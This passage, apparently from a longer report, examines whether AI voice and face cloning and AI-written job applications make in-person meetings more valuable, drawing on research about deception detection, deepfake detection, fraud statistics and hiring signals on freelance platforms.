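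*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) reached a similar result from a much larger body of research, combining studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Accuracy was 54% with both sound and picture, 53% with sound alone, and just over 50% with a silent picture. In studies that compared the formats directly, people judged about as accurately from a written transcript as from sound and picture together.

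Faces can also mislead. Bond and DePaulo found that viewers of silent video judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, but only 47% when they had one. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found a strong link between seeming incompetent and being judged a liar, so a nervous but honest job candidate could easily look dishonest. People have done better in some experiments. In one by Bond and colleagues that Frank describes, observers with money at stake were right 63% of the time about whether others were lying about their last job. But those observers were watching videotapes, so the result doesn't show that meeting in person helps.

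The research on lies suggests that meeting candidates in person helps the employer in the break-even calculation catch false ones mainly through physical checks, such as looking at a passport, because interviewers judge honesty hardly better than they would by guessing. If people lie less in person, meeting them also reduces the number of false claims to catch. The calculation leaves this out, so it may understate the premium.

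### When the person on screen may be fake

The experiments on cooperation by video, including Daytrader, paired participants with real people and gave them no reason to suspect that a partner's face was a deepfake or that an AI was writing the partner's lines. Even the "anonymous" players in the trust game with Facebook and text chat were students in the same session. The four-point gap between video and meeting in the public-goods game therefore measures the value of presence when people don't doubt who they are dealing with. If suspicion made a video call no better than anonymous play, the gap would be 49 points.

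Some older results suggest that suspicion would not do much damage, because people respond to faces even when the person is not there. Frank describes an experiment by Scharlemann and colleagues in which players thought they were dealing with the person in a photograph, but the photographs came from an image library and a computer made the partner's decisions. Players trusted 55% of the unsmiling faces and 68% of the smiling ones. In another experiment, by Burnham and Hare, a picture of a robot with humanlike eyes raised contributions in a public-goods game by 29%, although nobody could have mistaken the robot for a player. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to video calls. Players in the first experiment believed their partner was real, so it does not show how suspicious people would respond. In an experiment by Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann, photographs of the actual players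 had no effect.

Suspicion could change how people behave towards others, as well as how far they trust them. Walther cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people were significantly more dishonest with a machine than with a human. A seller who suspects that the buyer on the screen is software may therefore feel freer to lie, even if the buyer is real. But people may not become suspicious on their own. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* found that they did not with written messages.

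Researchers could test this directly by telling players that a certain share of the people on video are AI-generated, varying that share between groups, and asking how much players would pay to meet in person instead. They would need separate groups to test the effect of partners using AI to help them speak, since a player who is sure that a partner is real may still doubt that the words are the partner's own.

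The die game shows what such a test might find. In the original experiment, 61% of partners chose to roll, so trusting one was worth 0.61 × 5/6 × €12 = €6.10 on average, compared with the safe €5. Suppose that some video partners are fakes who never roll, that players can't tell which, and that meeting in person rules fakes out. Suppose also that players care only about their average winnings, and that real partners are as likely to roll on video as in person.

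| Chance that the partner on video is fake | Average value of trusting by video | Best choice by video | Premium on meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €6.10 | Trust | €0 |
| 10% | €5.49 | Trust | €0.61 |
| 18% | €5.00 | Either | €1.10 |
| 30% | €4.27 | Take the €5 | €1.10 |

The player's premium rises with the share of fakes until it reaches about 18%. Beyond that point, more fraud doesn't raise the premium, because a player who no longer trusts anyone on video can take the €5 instead. An employer with other ways to fill a job, or a buyer with a supplier it already knows, has a similar limit on what it would pay to meet a stranger.

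Real partners would also have a reason to pay for a meeting. Once players stop trusting people on video, an honest partner gets €5 instead of the €10 from being trusted and rolling, so they would pay up to €5 to meet in person if that restored trust. A real partner who planned to keep the €14 would pay up to €9. Turning up would prove that a partner was real, but dishonest partners would have more reason to do it than honest ones.

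## How well can AI imitate a person at a distance?

Fake partners did so much damage in the die game because players could not tell them from real ones. On real calls, people and software catch some fakes. The share they catch is dR in the break-even calculation, and a visit is worth more when dR is lower.

### How voice and face imitation work

*When voices can be cloned* explains that text-to-speech software turns typed words into speech, while voice conversion changes how a speaker sounds but keeps the words. Voice cloning copies a particular person's voice. A model already trained on many speakers takes a recording of that person and generates new speech with the same vocal characteristics.

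*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) notes that recent systems need only a short recording to clone a voice. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes of speech per person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned each voice from two of the 32 recordings they had of the speaker, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month.

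Live face replacement software tracks the face in front of the camera, generates the target's face with the same pose and expression, and blends it into each frame before the video reaches the call. Some programs use a model trained in advance on one person's face, while others work from photographs. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single public photo and a consumer graphics card can be enough.

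The maker of a pre-recorded fake can check it and redo the bad parts. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote. A magician had made the recording for $150 and did not have to make the voice answer questions.

A live fake has to respond within a second or two to whatever the other person says, which leaves no time to fix faults before that person sees or hears them. Usually a human impostor talks while software changes the face or voice, so the impostor still has to know what the real person would know. A language model can also supply the words, and Fortune (2025) published a forecast that software would generate entire video-call participants live.

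### Noticing that a voice is synthetic

Recognizing a synthetic voice is different from recognizing an impostor. Someone who has lost the ability to speak may use a clone of their own voice to speak as themselves, and a human mimic can impersonate someone without any synthetic audio.

Barrington and colleagues played 300 people an equal mix of real and cloned voices. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, against 50% for guessing, and did better with longer clips. In experiments with 50 listeners each, Lavan and colleagues found that people called clones human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Listeners called generic AI voices, which did not copy anyone, human only 41% of the time.

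In the largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 players of an online game tried to tell real speech from fakes made by 138 voice systems. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real clips. In a similar game in 2021, both figures were about 73%. Müller and Choong conclude that people detect fakes about as well as before but trust real speech less.

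That conclusion may be too strong, because the two games used different recordings. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners called the same real voices human 81% of the time when the fakes were generic, but only 62% when the fakes were clones. Better fakes in the 2026 game could likewise have made players doubt real voices, even if people's trust in voices in daily life had not changed. The steady average for fakes also includes many older systems. Players caught only 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, almost exactly what Barrington and colleagues found.

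People trying to spot an AI voice often listen for the wrong things. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged 16 scam-call clips and were right 37.5% of the time. The sample is too small to show that people do worse than chance. Many participants relied on pauses and filler words, which the researchers had written into both the human and AI scripts. The Manchester recruiter who looked for delays and filler phrases relied on similar signs.

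Training does not help people much in detecting fake voices. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not make their answers more accurate.

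### Noticing that it is the wrong person

Barrington and colleagues asked another 304 people, without mentioning AI, whether two clips came from the same person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question, using recordings of 100 public figures.

| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
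|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real clips of two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners rejected 41% of the clones, but they also rejected 31% of the genuine pairs, so they were worse at catching clones than the first figure suggests. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between a stranger's score and the real person's score a clone closes. In Tang and Groh's data, where the score is the percentage accepted, clones close (59 − 26) ÷ (69 − 26), or 77%, of the gap. The same calculation with the other study's medians gives 81%.

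Most of Tang and Groh's listeners could not name the speaker, so a longtime colleague might do better. But *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), which used video, found that people did worst with the harder fakes of people they knew, judging identity correctly only 23% of the time.

None of this helps with a stranger. An employer who has never heard a job candidate speak has nothing to compare the voice with, and can only hope to notice that it is synthetic.

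### Faces and video

In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues showed 524 people still images of faces, some real and some from one of five image generators. People without training were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, 78% with GPT-5 and 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024. The newer generators tended to make faces look too perfect. A fraudster could fool people more often than these images did, because he can choose the generator and discard the bad images, while the researchers used the images without selecting the most convincing ones.

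Training worked better here, provided it matched the generator. Training on the typical faults of GPT-5 images raised accuracy on those images from 82% to 94%. General training lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion images from 88% to 81%. The result for general training is more relevant to video calls, because someone on a call does not know which generator an impostor has chosen.

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 1,901 students watch 70 ten-second video clips, half of them fake. The students caught 50% of the fakes and wrongly called 25% of the real clips fake, for an overall accuracy of 63%. The fakes came from an older collection, so today's fakes would probably be harder to spot.

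All of these experiments used recordings. Almost no research seems to test whether people notice a face swap during a live conversation, the case that matters most for the premium on physical presence. A live call gives people more time and lets them ask questions, but an accountant taking a call from the boss doesn't know to look for a fake, as participants in experiments do. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that tests with isolated clips systematically overestimate how well people detect fake speech. Noticing something odd may not protect people either, since Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people went along with scam calls after voicing suspicion.

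### Automated detectors

Software can detect fakes much better than people can, but its accuracy often falls on new kinds of fakes. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time overall, but about 84% on two newer families of voice system. Müller also works at Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

The drop was far larger for video. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' best image detector was 97% accurate. Two other detectors scored 49% and 39% on videos from a collection they had not been trained on, where random guessing would score 50%. The better of the two caught 83% of the fakes but also flagged 86% of the real videos as fake. Both were older programs, and newer ones trained on similar videos would presumably have done better. But a firm's detector will also face fakes unlike those it was trained on whenever fraudsters change their tools.

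Firc and colleagues tested a system that detects face swaps during a live session. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 with a live face swap, while the software prompted them to perform random actions such as turning their head, smiling or covering part of their face. The system missed 2 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. This is a good result against two face-swap programs that the underlying detectors had not been trained on. However, the sample was very small, and the researchers left out sessions in which someone ran out of time.

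### Asking the caller to turn sideways

*Business execs are facing a new threat* (Kahn, 2022) reported experts' advice for spotting a face-swap by eye, which was to ask the caller to turn sideways or pass an object in front of their face. Face-swap software had few profile pictures of most people to learn from, and a 90-degree turn hid half of the points it used to position the mask, so the picture often warped. Objects in front of the face also caused errors. The researchers who gave this advice warned that it might stop working.

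Asking people on video to move their head or cover part of their face has partly stopped working as a way to expose fakes. Firc and colleagues measured how often their detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, which would be 50% for guessing. For one of the two programs tested, which works from photographs, the figure was 91% when the person sat still, 94% when they moved their head, and 84% when they covered part of their face. The program had a feature that keeps hands in front of the generated face, which may explain the drop. For the other program, head movement raised the figure from 85% to 93%, though the improvement was not statistically clear for either program. Averaging over several random actions raised the figure for both programs together from 88% to 99%.

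These results are for software, which can detect faults that people miss, so they don't show that someone watching the call would notice anything. A face that warps when the caller turns is still a good reason to hang up, but the absence of warping is only weak evidence that the caller is real.

The fakes also took about a second longer to complete each action, but a bad connection can cause the same delay. Perry Carpenter of KnowBe4, a security-training company, said in Biometric Update's *Deepfakes, social engineering working together to ‘break human judgment’* that people should not always expect a visible or audible sign. He recommends confirming the request through a separate, previously known channel, such as by calling back a stored number, which works even if the fake is perfect.

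### Why most flagged callers are real

Suppose 1% of callers are fake, and a detector flags 90% of the fakes but also 5% of real callers. Out of 10,000 callers, 100 are fake and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 real callers, so only 90 of the 585 flagged callers, or about 15%, are fake. Most flagged callers are real because real callers outnumber fakes 99 to 1.

The table repeats this sum with error rates from the experiments, as if they applied to real calls.

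| Who or what is checking | Fakes flagged | Real callers flagged | Flagged callers who are fake, if 1% of all callers are | The same, if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 90% | 5% | 15% | 67% |
| Live check with random actions (Firc and colleagues) | 97% | 11% | 8% | 49% |
| People hearing voice clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 33% | 1.8% | 17% |
| People watching recorded video (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 50% | 25% | 2.0% | 18% |
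| Older detector on unfamiliar video (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 83% | 86% | 1.0% | 10% |

When an untrained person suspects that a caller is fake, that caller is about twice as likely to be fake as the average caller, for both voice and video. If 1% of all callers are fake, the chance is still only about 2%. A warning from the older video detector doesn't change the chance that a caller is fake.

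A reasonably good detector can be very useful for deciding whom to meet. In the break-even example, a meeting costs $600 and is worth $800 if 1% of candidates are false, so without a detector the employer meets every candidate. With the detector in the example, meeting a flagged candidate is worth about $12,300 and meeting any other candidate is worth about $85, so the employer meets only the 585 flagged candidates out of 10,000. The employer holds 94% fewer meetings, and each is worth about 15 times as much.

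This holds up fairly well with a worse detector. If the detector still flagged 5% of real candidates, it would have to catch fewer than about 29% of the false ones before the employer went back to meeting everyone. But a detector for synthetic faces and voices cannot catch AI-assisted performance, because the candidate's face and voice are real.

### How common is deepfake fraud?

The best official figures come from the FBI's annual internet crime report for 2025, the first to cover AI separately. It counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4% of all reported losses and about $40,000 per complaint.

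The FBI's figure of $893 million covers losses from complaints that mentioned AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so not all of them were confirmed deepfakes. Some involved fake social media profiles or identity documents. About $632 million of the losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Such scams often begin with a fake profile or a celebrity video and need no live imitation. The losses from someone impersonating a particular person on a live call must therefore be well below $893 million, unless many victims did not report them.

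The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, and someone fooled by a good clone may never find out that it was one. People may also blame AI when none was used, since being fooled by a deepfake is less embarrassing than having believed an ordinary liar. In 2022 an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance said that criminals had used a deepfake of him on Zoom calls, but Kahn reported that the executive gave no evidence and that some experts doubted the claim.

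Figures from businesses tend to be more dramatic. Citigroup's *AI Deepfakes* (2025) estimates that nearly 5% of all fraud attempts in 2024 involved deepfake elements, and its *Exec-X* (2026) reports a 47-fold increase in deepfake incidents since 2022. The first figure depends heavily on what counts as an attempt, since one fraudster can try the same fake on a thousand accounts. The second is hard to interpret without the starting number, since a rise from 10 incidents to 470 is also a 47-fold increase.

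None of these figures measures the share of callers who are fake, which is required for the break-even calculation. A bank could estimate that share for its own customers by taking a random sample of calls, phoning each customer back on their stored number and asking whether they had really called. If one caller in 1,000 were fake, the bank would have to check about 3,000 calls to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

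## What do employers rely on once anyone can generate a good application?

An employer may know that every applicant is real and still not know who can do the job well or who really wants it, because a language model can write all their applications.

Employers rarely hire whoever asks for the least money. The Wharton economist Judd Kessler calls hiring a "hidden market", one in which price alone can't determine who gets what, according to Fortune's *Is the cover letter dead* (2026). In Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, he explains that a good cover letter used to show quality, because strong candidates could write one more easily, and interest, because only people who wanted the job would spend hours on it.

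### How a signal stops working

A costly signal is an action that shows quality or seriousness because people who lack those traits would find it too hard or expensive to copy. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973.

Suppose half of all applicants are able and half are less able. An able worker is worth $200 to an employer and a less able one $100, and employers compete, so they pay what they think a worker is worth. Writing a well-tailored letter takes an able applicant $40 worth of time. It takes a less able applicant $130 worth, because they have to look up what the able one already knows. If employers pay $200 to applicants who send such a letter and $100 to everyone else, the extra $100 justifies the time only for able applicants. Only they write letters, so employers are right to pay letter-writers more.

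Now suppose AI cuts the cost of writing a letter to $1 for both types of applicant. Everyone sends one, because employers would assume that anyone who didn't was less able. Employers can't tell the two types apart, so they pay everyone the average of $150. After the cost of the letter, able applicants make $149 instead of $160, and less able ones make $149 instead of $100. Applicants as a group are better off because they spend little time on letters. The harm comes when an employer has only one job to fill and picks the wrong person.

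A letter becomes a weaker signal of ability well before the cost of writing one nears zero. If AI only halved that cost, to $65 for less able applicants, slightly more than half of them would write a letter. Employers would then pay letter-writers $165, and a less able applicant would be equally well off with or without a letter.

### A trip as a signal

AI has not made travel cheaper, so a trip might replace the cover letter as a sign of interest. Kessler suggests that when video interviews are common, offering to interview in person is a costly signal of interest, as is taking an employee out for coffee, because the applicant can't use that hour for anything else. He gives no data on how well this works, but the logic is easy to check.

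Suppose turning up in person raises an applicant's chance of an offer by 20 percentage points and costs $300 in fares and lost time. Someone who particularly wants this job values it at $5,000 more than their next-best option, so the trip is worth $1,000 to them. Someone who applies everywhere values it at only $500 more, so the trip is worth $100. Only the first applicant travels, and the employer can infer that they are serious.

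If the employer refunds the fare and the trip takes only $50 worth of the applicant's time, an applicant who badly wants the job and one who is less interested will both travel. An employer that pays for a finalist's flight can check a passport, but it learns little about how much the finalist wants the job.

Travel costs also vary for reasons unrelated to interest. A keen applicant on another continent might stay home because the trip costs $1,500, while a half-interested one who lives nearby comes in. Good and bad programmers pay the same fare, so paying it doesn't show ability.

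The cost of travel doesn't deter people who stand to gain more from deceit than the trip costs. A fraudster hoping to steal $100,000 would pay $300 to travel unless he expected to be caught when he arrived.

### Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether written applications had worked as costly signals. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and a price bid. The data cover 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

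Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model score each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job: whether the worker had read the details, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal, understood how complex the task was, and shown initiative. The other four were relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Scores on the first five counted double, but were set to zero if the proposal differed by less than 4% from another by the same worker. The total was scaled to run from 0 to 18. In a small sample, the model's scores were as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

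They then estimated how tailoring, price and reputation affected an employer's choice between applicants, counting only applications the employer had probably seen. The table gives the price cut that would have helped an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement (roughly a typical difference between applicants).

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
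| Value of better tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The value of tailoring fell by 42%, while the value of reputation rose by 65%. Proposals' scores varied more than before, but employers paid less attention to the differences. This was reasonable because tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted this, but employers couldn't see it.

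Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading each job post and writing a proposal. A typical job attracted dozens of applicants, so workers repeated this effort many times for each job they won, which made it large enough to work as a signal. An AI tool could undermine that signal by saving them only a minute or two per application.

Reputation may have come to matter more for another reason. Applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63, and the platform ranks them mostly by reputation and past performance. An employer with 63 proposals to read may rely more on the ranking to save time, whether or not AI wrote them.

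### Who gets hired in the simulation

AI changed the work itself as well as the applications, so comparing hiring before and after ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of losing the signal that applications carried. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market in which able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from their bid and the time they spent on the application. Then they simulated the same market with proposals that contained no information about ability.

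In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price once they could no longer stand out.

Employers in the simulation were slightly better off, by less than 1%, because lower prices made up for worse workers. An employer in that position has little reason to pay for a meeting. In the model, a worker at the 80th percentile of ability was worth an estimated $97 more to an employer than one at the 20th, so even a meeting that revealed ability perfectly would not justify a $600 trip to choose between them.

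The simulation probably overstates the damage. Real employers still paid something for tailoring after ChatGPT, and they could look for new signals, which simulated employers could not. Reputation may also be a better substitute than the model's estimates imply. Reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability, but the model estimates ability from the effort workers put into proposals, so that figure leaves out whatever else reputation might reveal. In the real data, reputation did predict five-star work, and employers valued workers in the highest reputation group about $87 more than complete newcomers, apart from any difference in estimated ability.

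### A cover-letter tool

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines a button that the same platform, Freelancer.com, introduced in April 2023 to write proposals for workers on some paid plans. The study covers 5.5 million proposals for PHP programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. It measures tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shares with the job post.

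Using the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, from a base of about 7%. A callback on this platform is a private online chat. The estimate is imprecise, and the benefit faded after two months. Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and job offers weakened by 79%, although workers used the tool for only about 17% of proposals.

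A minority of AI users can do this much damage because employers don't know which proposals to distrust. In Cui and colleagues' model, a letter's quality is the worker's productivity plus random noise, plus a fixed boost if the worker has AI. In their simulations, half of workers have AI, and it raises quality by 1. Before AI, an employer who received a letter scoring 2 would estimate the worker's productivity at 1, where the average is 0. Afterwards, there is a 68% chance that the writer had AI, and the estimate drops to 0.66. Employers have the most reason to suspect AI in the best letters, so a talented worker who writes without it loses out.

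After the tool arrived, a worker's rank by review score became about 5% better at predicting callbacks, but no better at predicting offers. This shift towards reputation is much smaller than Galdin and Silbert's figures suggest, perhaps because the data cover only the first five months. The share of jobs on which employers chatted with at least one applicant did not change, nor did the share awarded or the share completed. Employers may have chatted with more applicants per job, but there is no sign that they urgently needed more contact.

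### Graduate jobs

Employers hiring freelance coders have an unusually large number of reviews to rely on. *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) studies entry-level jobs, for which applicants have little work history. The Journal of Labor Economics accepted the final version in February.

In one experiment, 137 students in the Netherlands each wrote an application letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Some could use ChatGPT, and the companies' recruiters did not know which. ChatGPT improved the letters by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained most, but recruiters were no more likely to want to interview applicants who used it. Recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. ChatGPT improved the standard parts of a letter but not the part about why the applicant wanted the job. It also cut grammatical errors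 by 39% but used longer words, which made the text harder to read.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which letters involved AI. They rated the best human-written letters more highly when the researchers told them which letters involved AI. So recruiters would value proof that an applicant wrote a good letter unaided, but they can't get it from the letter.

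The students used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. Given a few details about an applicant, a current model can write a plausible account of why they want to work at Philips. If that makes written motivation worthless too, recruiters lose the information they cared about most, and applicants could supply some of it by travelling at their own expense. Presence is therefore a more plausible replacement signal for graduate jobs than for freelance coding, although the experiment did not test this.

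### When ability matters less

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, raise the possibility that employers instead care less about who is better. They followed 49,610 freelancers on another platform, Upwork, through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They used each freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation and price to predict how much work that person would get each quarter. They measured the weight of each kind of information by adding it to every combination of the others and averaging the change in the prediction.

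After ChatGPT's release, the combined weight of the first three factors fell 7.8% in the trades most exposed to AI, such as translation, compared with unexposed trades, while the weight of price rose 1.1%. In the latest year of data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

The 7.8% is weaker evidence than it seems. The four weights must add up to predicted demand, so when the number of contracts in the most exposed trades fell by about 7%, some of the weights had to fall too. Profiles and past contracts also reveal a worker's trade. If clients wanted fewer translators, translators' profiles would appear to lose weight even if clients still chose between translators as before. The increase in the weight on price is harder to explain this way.

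In a second, more convincing test, the gap in demand between workers with strong and weak profiles narrowed by about 6% more in the most exposed trades than in unexposed ones. Demand also shifted towards cheaper workers by about 8% in the latest year, though the shift over the whole period was not statistically significant. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI makes workers' output more alike, so clients see less reason to pay for a better worker.

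AI could lower the premium on physical presence if it makes ability matter less. Employers should pay more for other ways to judge ability when letters stop revealing it, but the less ability matters, the less any way of judging it is worth. If AI reduced the $97 difference between two programmers to $30, even a perfect test would be worth no more than $30.

The results from the two platforms also differ on what replaced the old signals. Reputation gained value on Freelancer.com, but employers on Upwork gave it 2.9% less weight and gave price more. On Freelancer.com, a given price cut helped an applicant about as much after ChatGPT as before. There is reasonable evidence that employers of coders turned to past reviews, but the evidence that employers in general turned to price is more mixed.

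These findings provide no evidence that employers turned to meetings, which weakens the case that AI will make presence more valuable across the board. But the platforms are for remote work, mostly small jobs, and the researchers had no data on meetings. The results show that employers do not automatically turn to presence when a signal stops being reliable, but they do not show what employers do when more is at stake.

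### Choosing a replacement

Meeting candidates in person makes more sense when a bad hire would cost the firm more. Suppose the better of two finalists for a permanent job would be worth $10,000 more to the firm over their time there, and flying both in costs $1,200. Meeting them is worth the expense if it raises the chance of choosing the better one by more than 12 percentage points.

For small jobs, a paid trial is usually cheaper. Galdin told Tuck School of Business that employers could hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest, and suggested live conversations and tests for more valuable work. The average completed job on Freelancer.com paid $334 in 2024, so that trial would cost about $33. If the employer only wants the finished product, it also matters less whether the worker used AI, since someone who does the first tenth well with AI can probably do the rest.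 A trial is less practical for a permanent job if the applicant would have to leave their current job to take it.

Kessler argues that it doesn't matter whether a former boss used AI to write a recommendation, as long as the boss stands by it. In a trial he ran with Sara Heller, young people who received a letter of recommendation from their summer-job supervisor were 4.5% more likely to be employed over the next year and earned 4.9% more over four years. An employer still has to check that the referee exists, but calling the company's main number is much cheaper than a flight.

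Newcomers have no reviews and often no former boss to vouch for them. Before ChatGPT, an applicant on Freelancer.com whose reputation was one standard deviation below a rival's could offset 92% of the disadvantage by writing a proposal one standard deviation better. By 2024, the same improvement offset only 32%. Newcomers can bid less instead, but only if they can afford to work for very little. Galdin and Silbert estimated that over a quarter of workers would have paid to be hired, probably because a first job brings a first review.

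Meeting in person could help newcomers, who may value it more than employers do, because an employer can choose the safer option of hiring someone with good reviews. A newcomer has no such fallback and might gladly pay for the trip, but this favours people who have money and live nearby. On Freelancer.com, many of the workers live in India or Pakistan, and a third of the employers are in the United States. The average winning bid before ChatGPT was $113, too little to justify flying between those countries to show interest in a job.

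## Are job interviews moving back to in-person meetings?

Some large employers have started interviewing candidates for permanent jobs in person again. Most reports of this go back to one Wall Street Journal article from August 2025, *AI Is Forcing the Return of the In-Person Job Interview* (Smith, 2025). Smith wrote that more candidates were reading AI answers off screen, especially in technical interviews, and that in rarer cases scammers were using AI to impersonate job seekers to steal data or money once hired.

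Google, Cisco and McKinsey have brought back face-to-face interviews at some point in hiring, according to Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots*. *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2025) adds that in about early 2024 McKinsey began asking managers to meet candidates at least once before making an offer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast in June 2025 that the company would introduce at least one in-person round, to make sure "the fundamentals are there".

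These rules are modest because a company can require one in-person meeting before an offer and still hold four earlier rounds by video. Only people who reach the last round have to travel. The evidence about these companies is also repetitive. In December 2026, Dynamic Business' *Boomerang hires, fake candidates and AI interviewers* still used Pichai's remark as its example of a company returning to in-person interviews.

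### How much has changed?

The most quoted figure comes from Coda Search/Staffing, a Dallas recruitment firm, which estimated that its clients' requests for in-person interviews rose from 5% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The Interview Guys' *In-Person Interviews Make a Comeback to Combat AI Fraud*, a post on a careers blog, calls this a 500% increase in demand. That percentage is calculated correctly, but it is based on one firm's estimate for its own clients. If Coda had 40 clients and the percentages are shares of clients, the number asking for in-person interviews rose from 2 to 12, and some of those 12 may have wanted them for only one or two jobs.

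*72% of Companies Are Fighting AI Fraud With In-Person Interviews*, a headline on the same blog, The Interview Guys, suggests a much bigger shift. Other accounts say the 72% refers to recruiting leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner, not to companies. A recruiting leader who invited a single finalist to the office could truthfully answer yes, so the figure doesn't show how many interviews take place in person.

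The best data are for British graduates and school leavers. The Institute of Student Employers' *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* asked 124 employers which selection methods they used at each stage. At the final stage, 53% held face-to-face interviews and 52% ran face-to-face assessment centres, where candidates do several exercises in front of assessors. At least 75% met candidates in person before deciding whom to hire. Many of the same employers also assessed candidates remotely, with 55% using online interviews or virtual assessment centres at the second stage.

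The starting point therefore varied widely from place to place. Coda's clients rarely asked for meetings in 2024, while most of these British employers were meeting their finalists by 2025. ISE asked about selection methods in more detail than in earlier years, so its survey can't show whether the 75% was a rise. ISE attributed the meetings mainly to employers' wish to judge candidates' quality and cultural fit, a wish that long predates generative AI. But 33% of employers said AI was leading them to redesign their selection process, up from 23% a year earlier.

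The 75% is also a share of employers, so one that screens 500 people by video and meets 20 in person counts the same as one that meets everyone in person.

### How many candidates cheat?

Estimates of cheating range from a few per cent to more than a third, mostly because the surveys ask different questions. ISE (2026) found that 92% of employers suspected or confirmed misconduct, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. According to Tech Times UK, 66% of employers had at least one case of a graduate misusing AI in an interview. However, an employer that interviews 100 people and notices every case has a 63% chance of finding at least one even if only 1% of candidates cheat, so large employers would report misconduct whether it was rare or common.

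In a 2025 survey by the careers service Prospects, one in ten students said they had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews, according to Prospects Luminate. Fabric, which sells an AI interviewing platform, reported a much higher rate after analyzing nearly 20,000 interviews from July 2025 to January 2026. It found "signs of cheating" in 38.5% of candidates, and in 48% of those for technical jobs, according to SHRM Labs' *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* (2026).

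The two results may not conflict. If 10% of candidates cheated, and software caught 90% of them but also flagged a third of honest candidates, it would flag 39% of all candidates. Most of Fabric's flags would then be false alarms. Students may also have under-reported their cheating, so the true share could be well above 10%.

A study covered by Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, found that 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they had mistaken for AI. Each recruiter may have rejected only a few, but a candidate rejected this way might gladly pay to interview in person.

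Impersonation seems to be rarer than AI-assisted performance. In a Gartner survey of 3,000 job seekers, 6% admitted to interview fraud, which included having someone else stand in for them. The share of interviews affected could be lower. If each of these people cheated in one interview out of 20, it would be only 0.3%. The first worked example had a break-even fraud rate of 0.75%, so meeting in person would be worthwhile at 6% but not at 0.3%.

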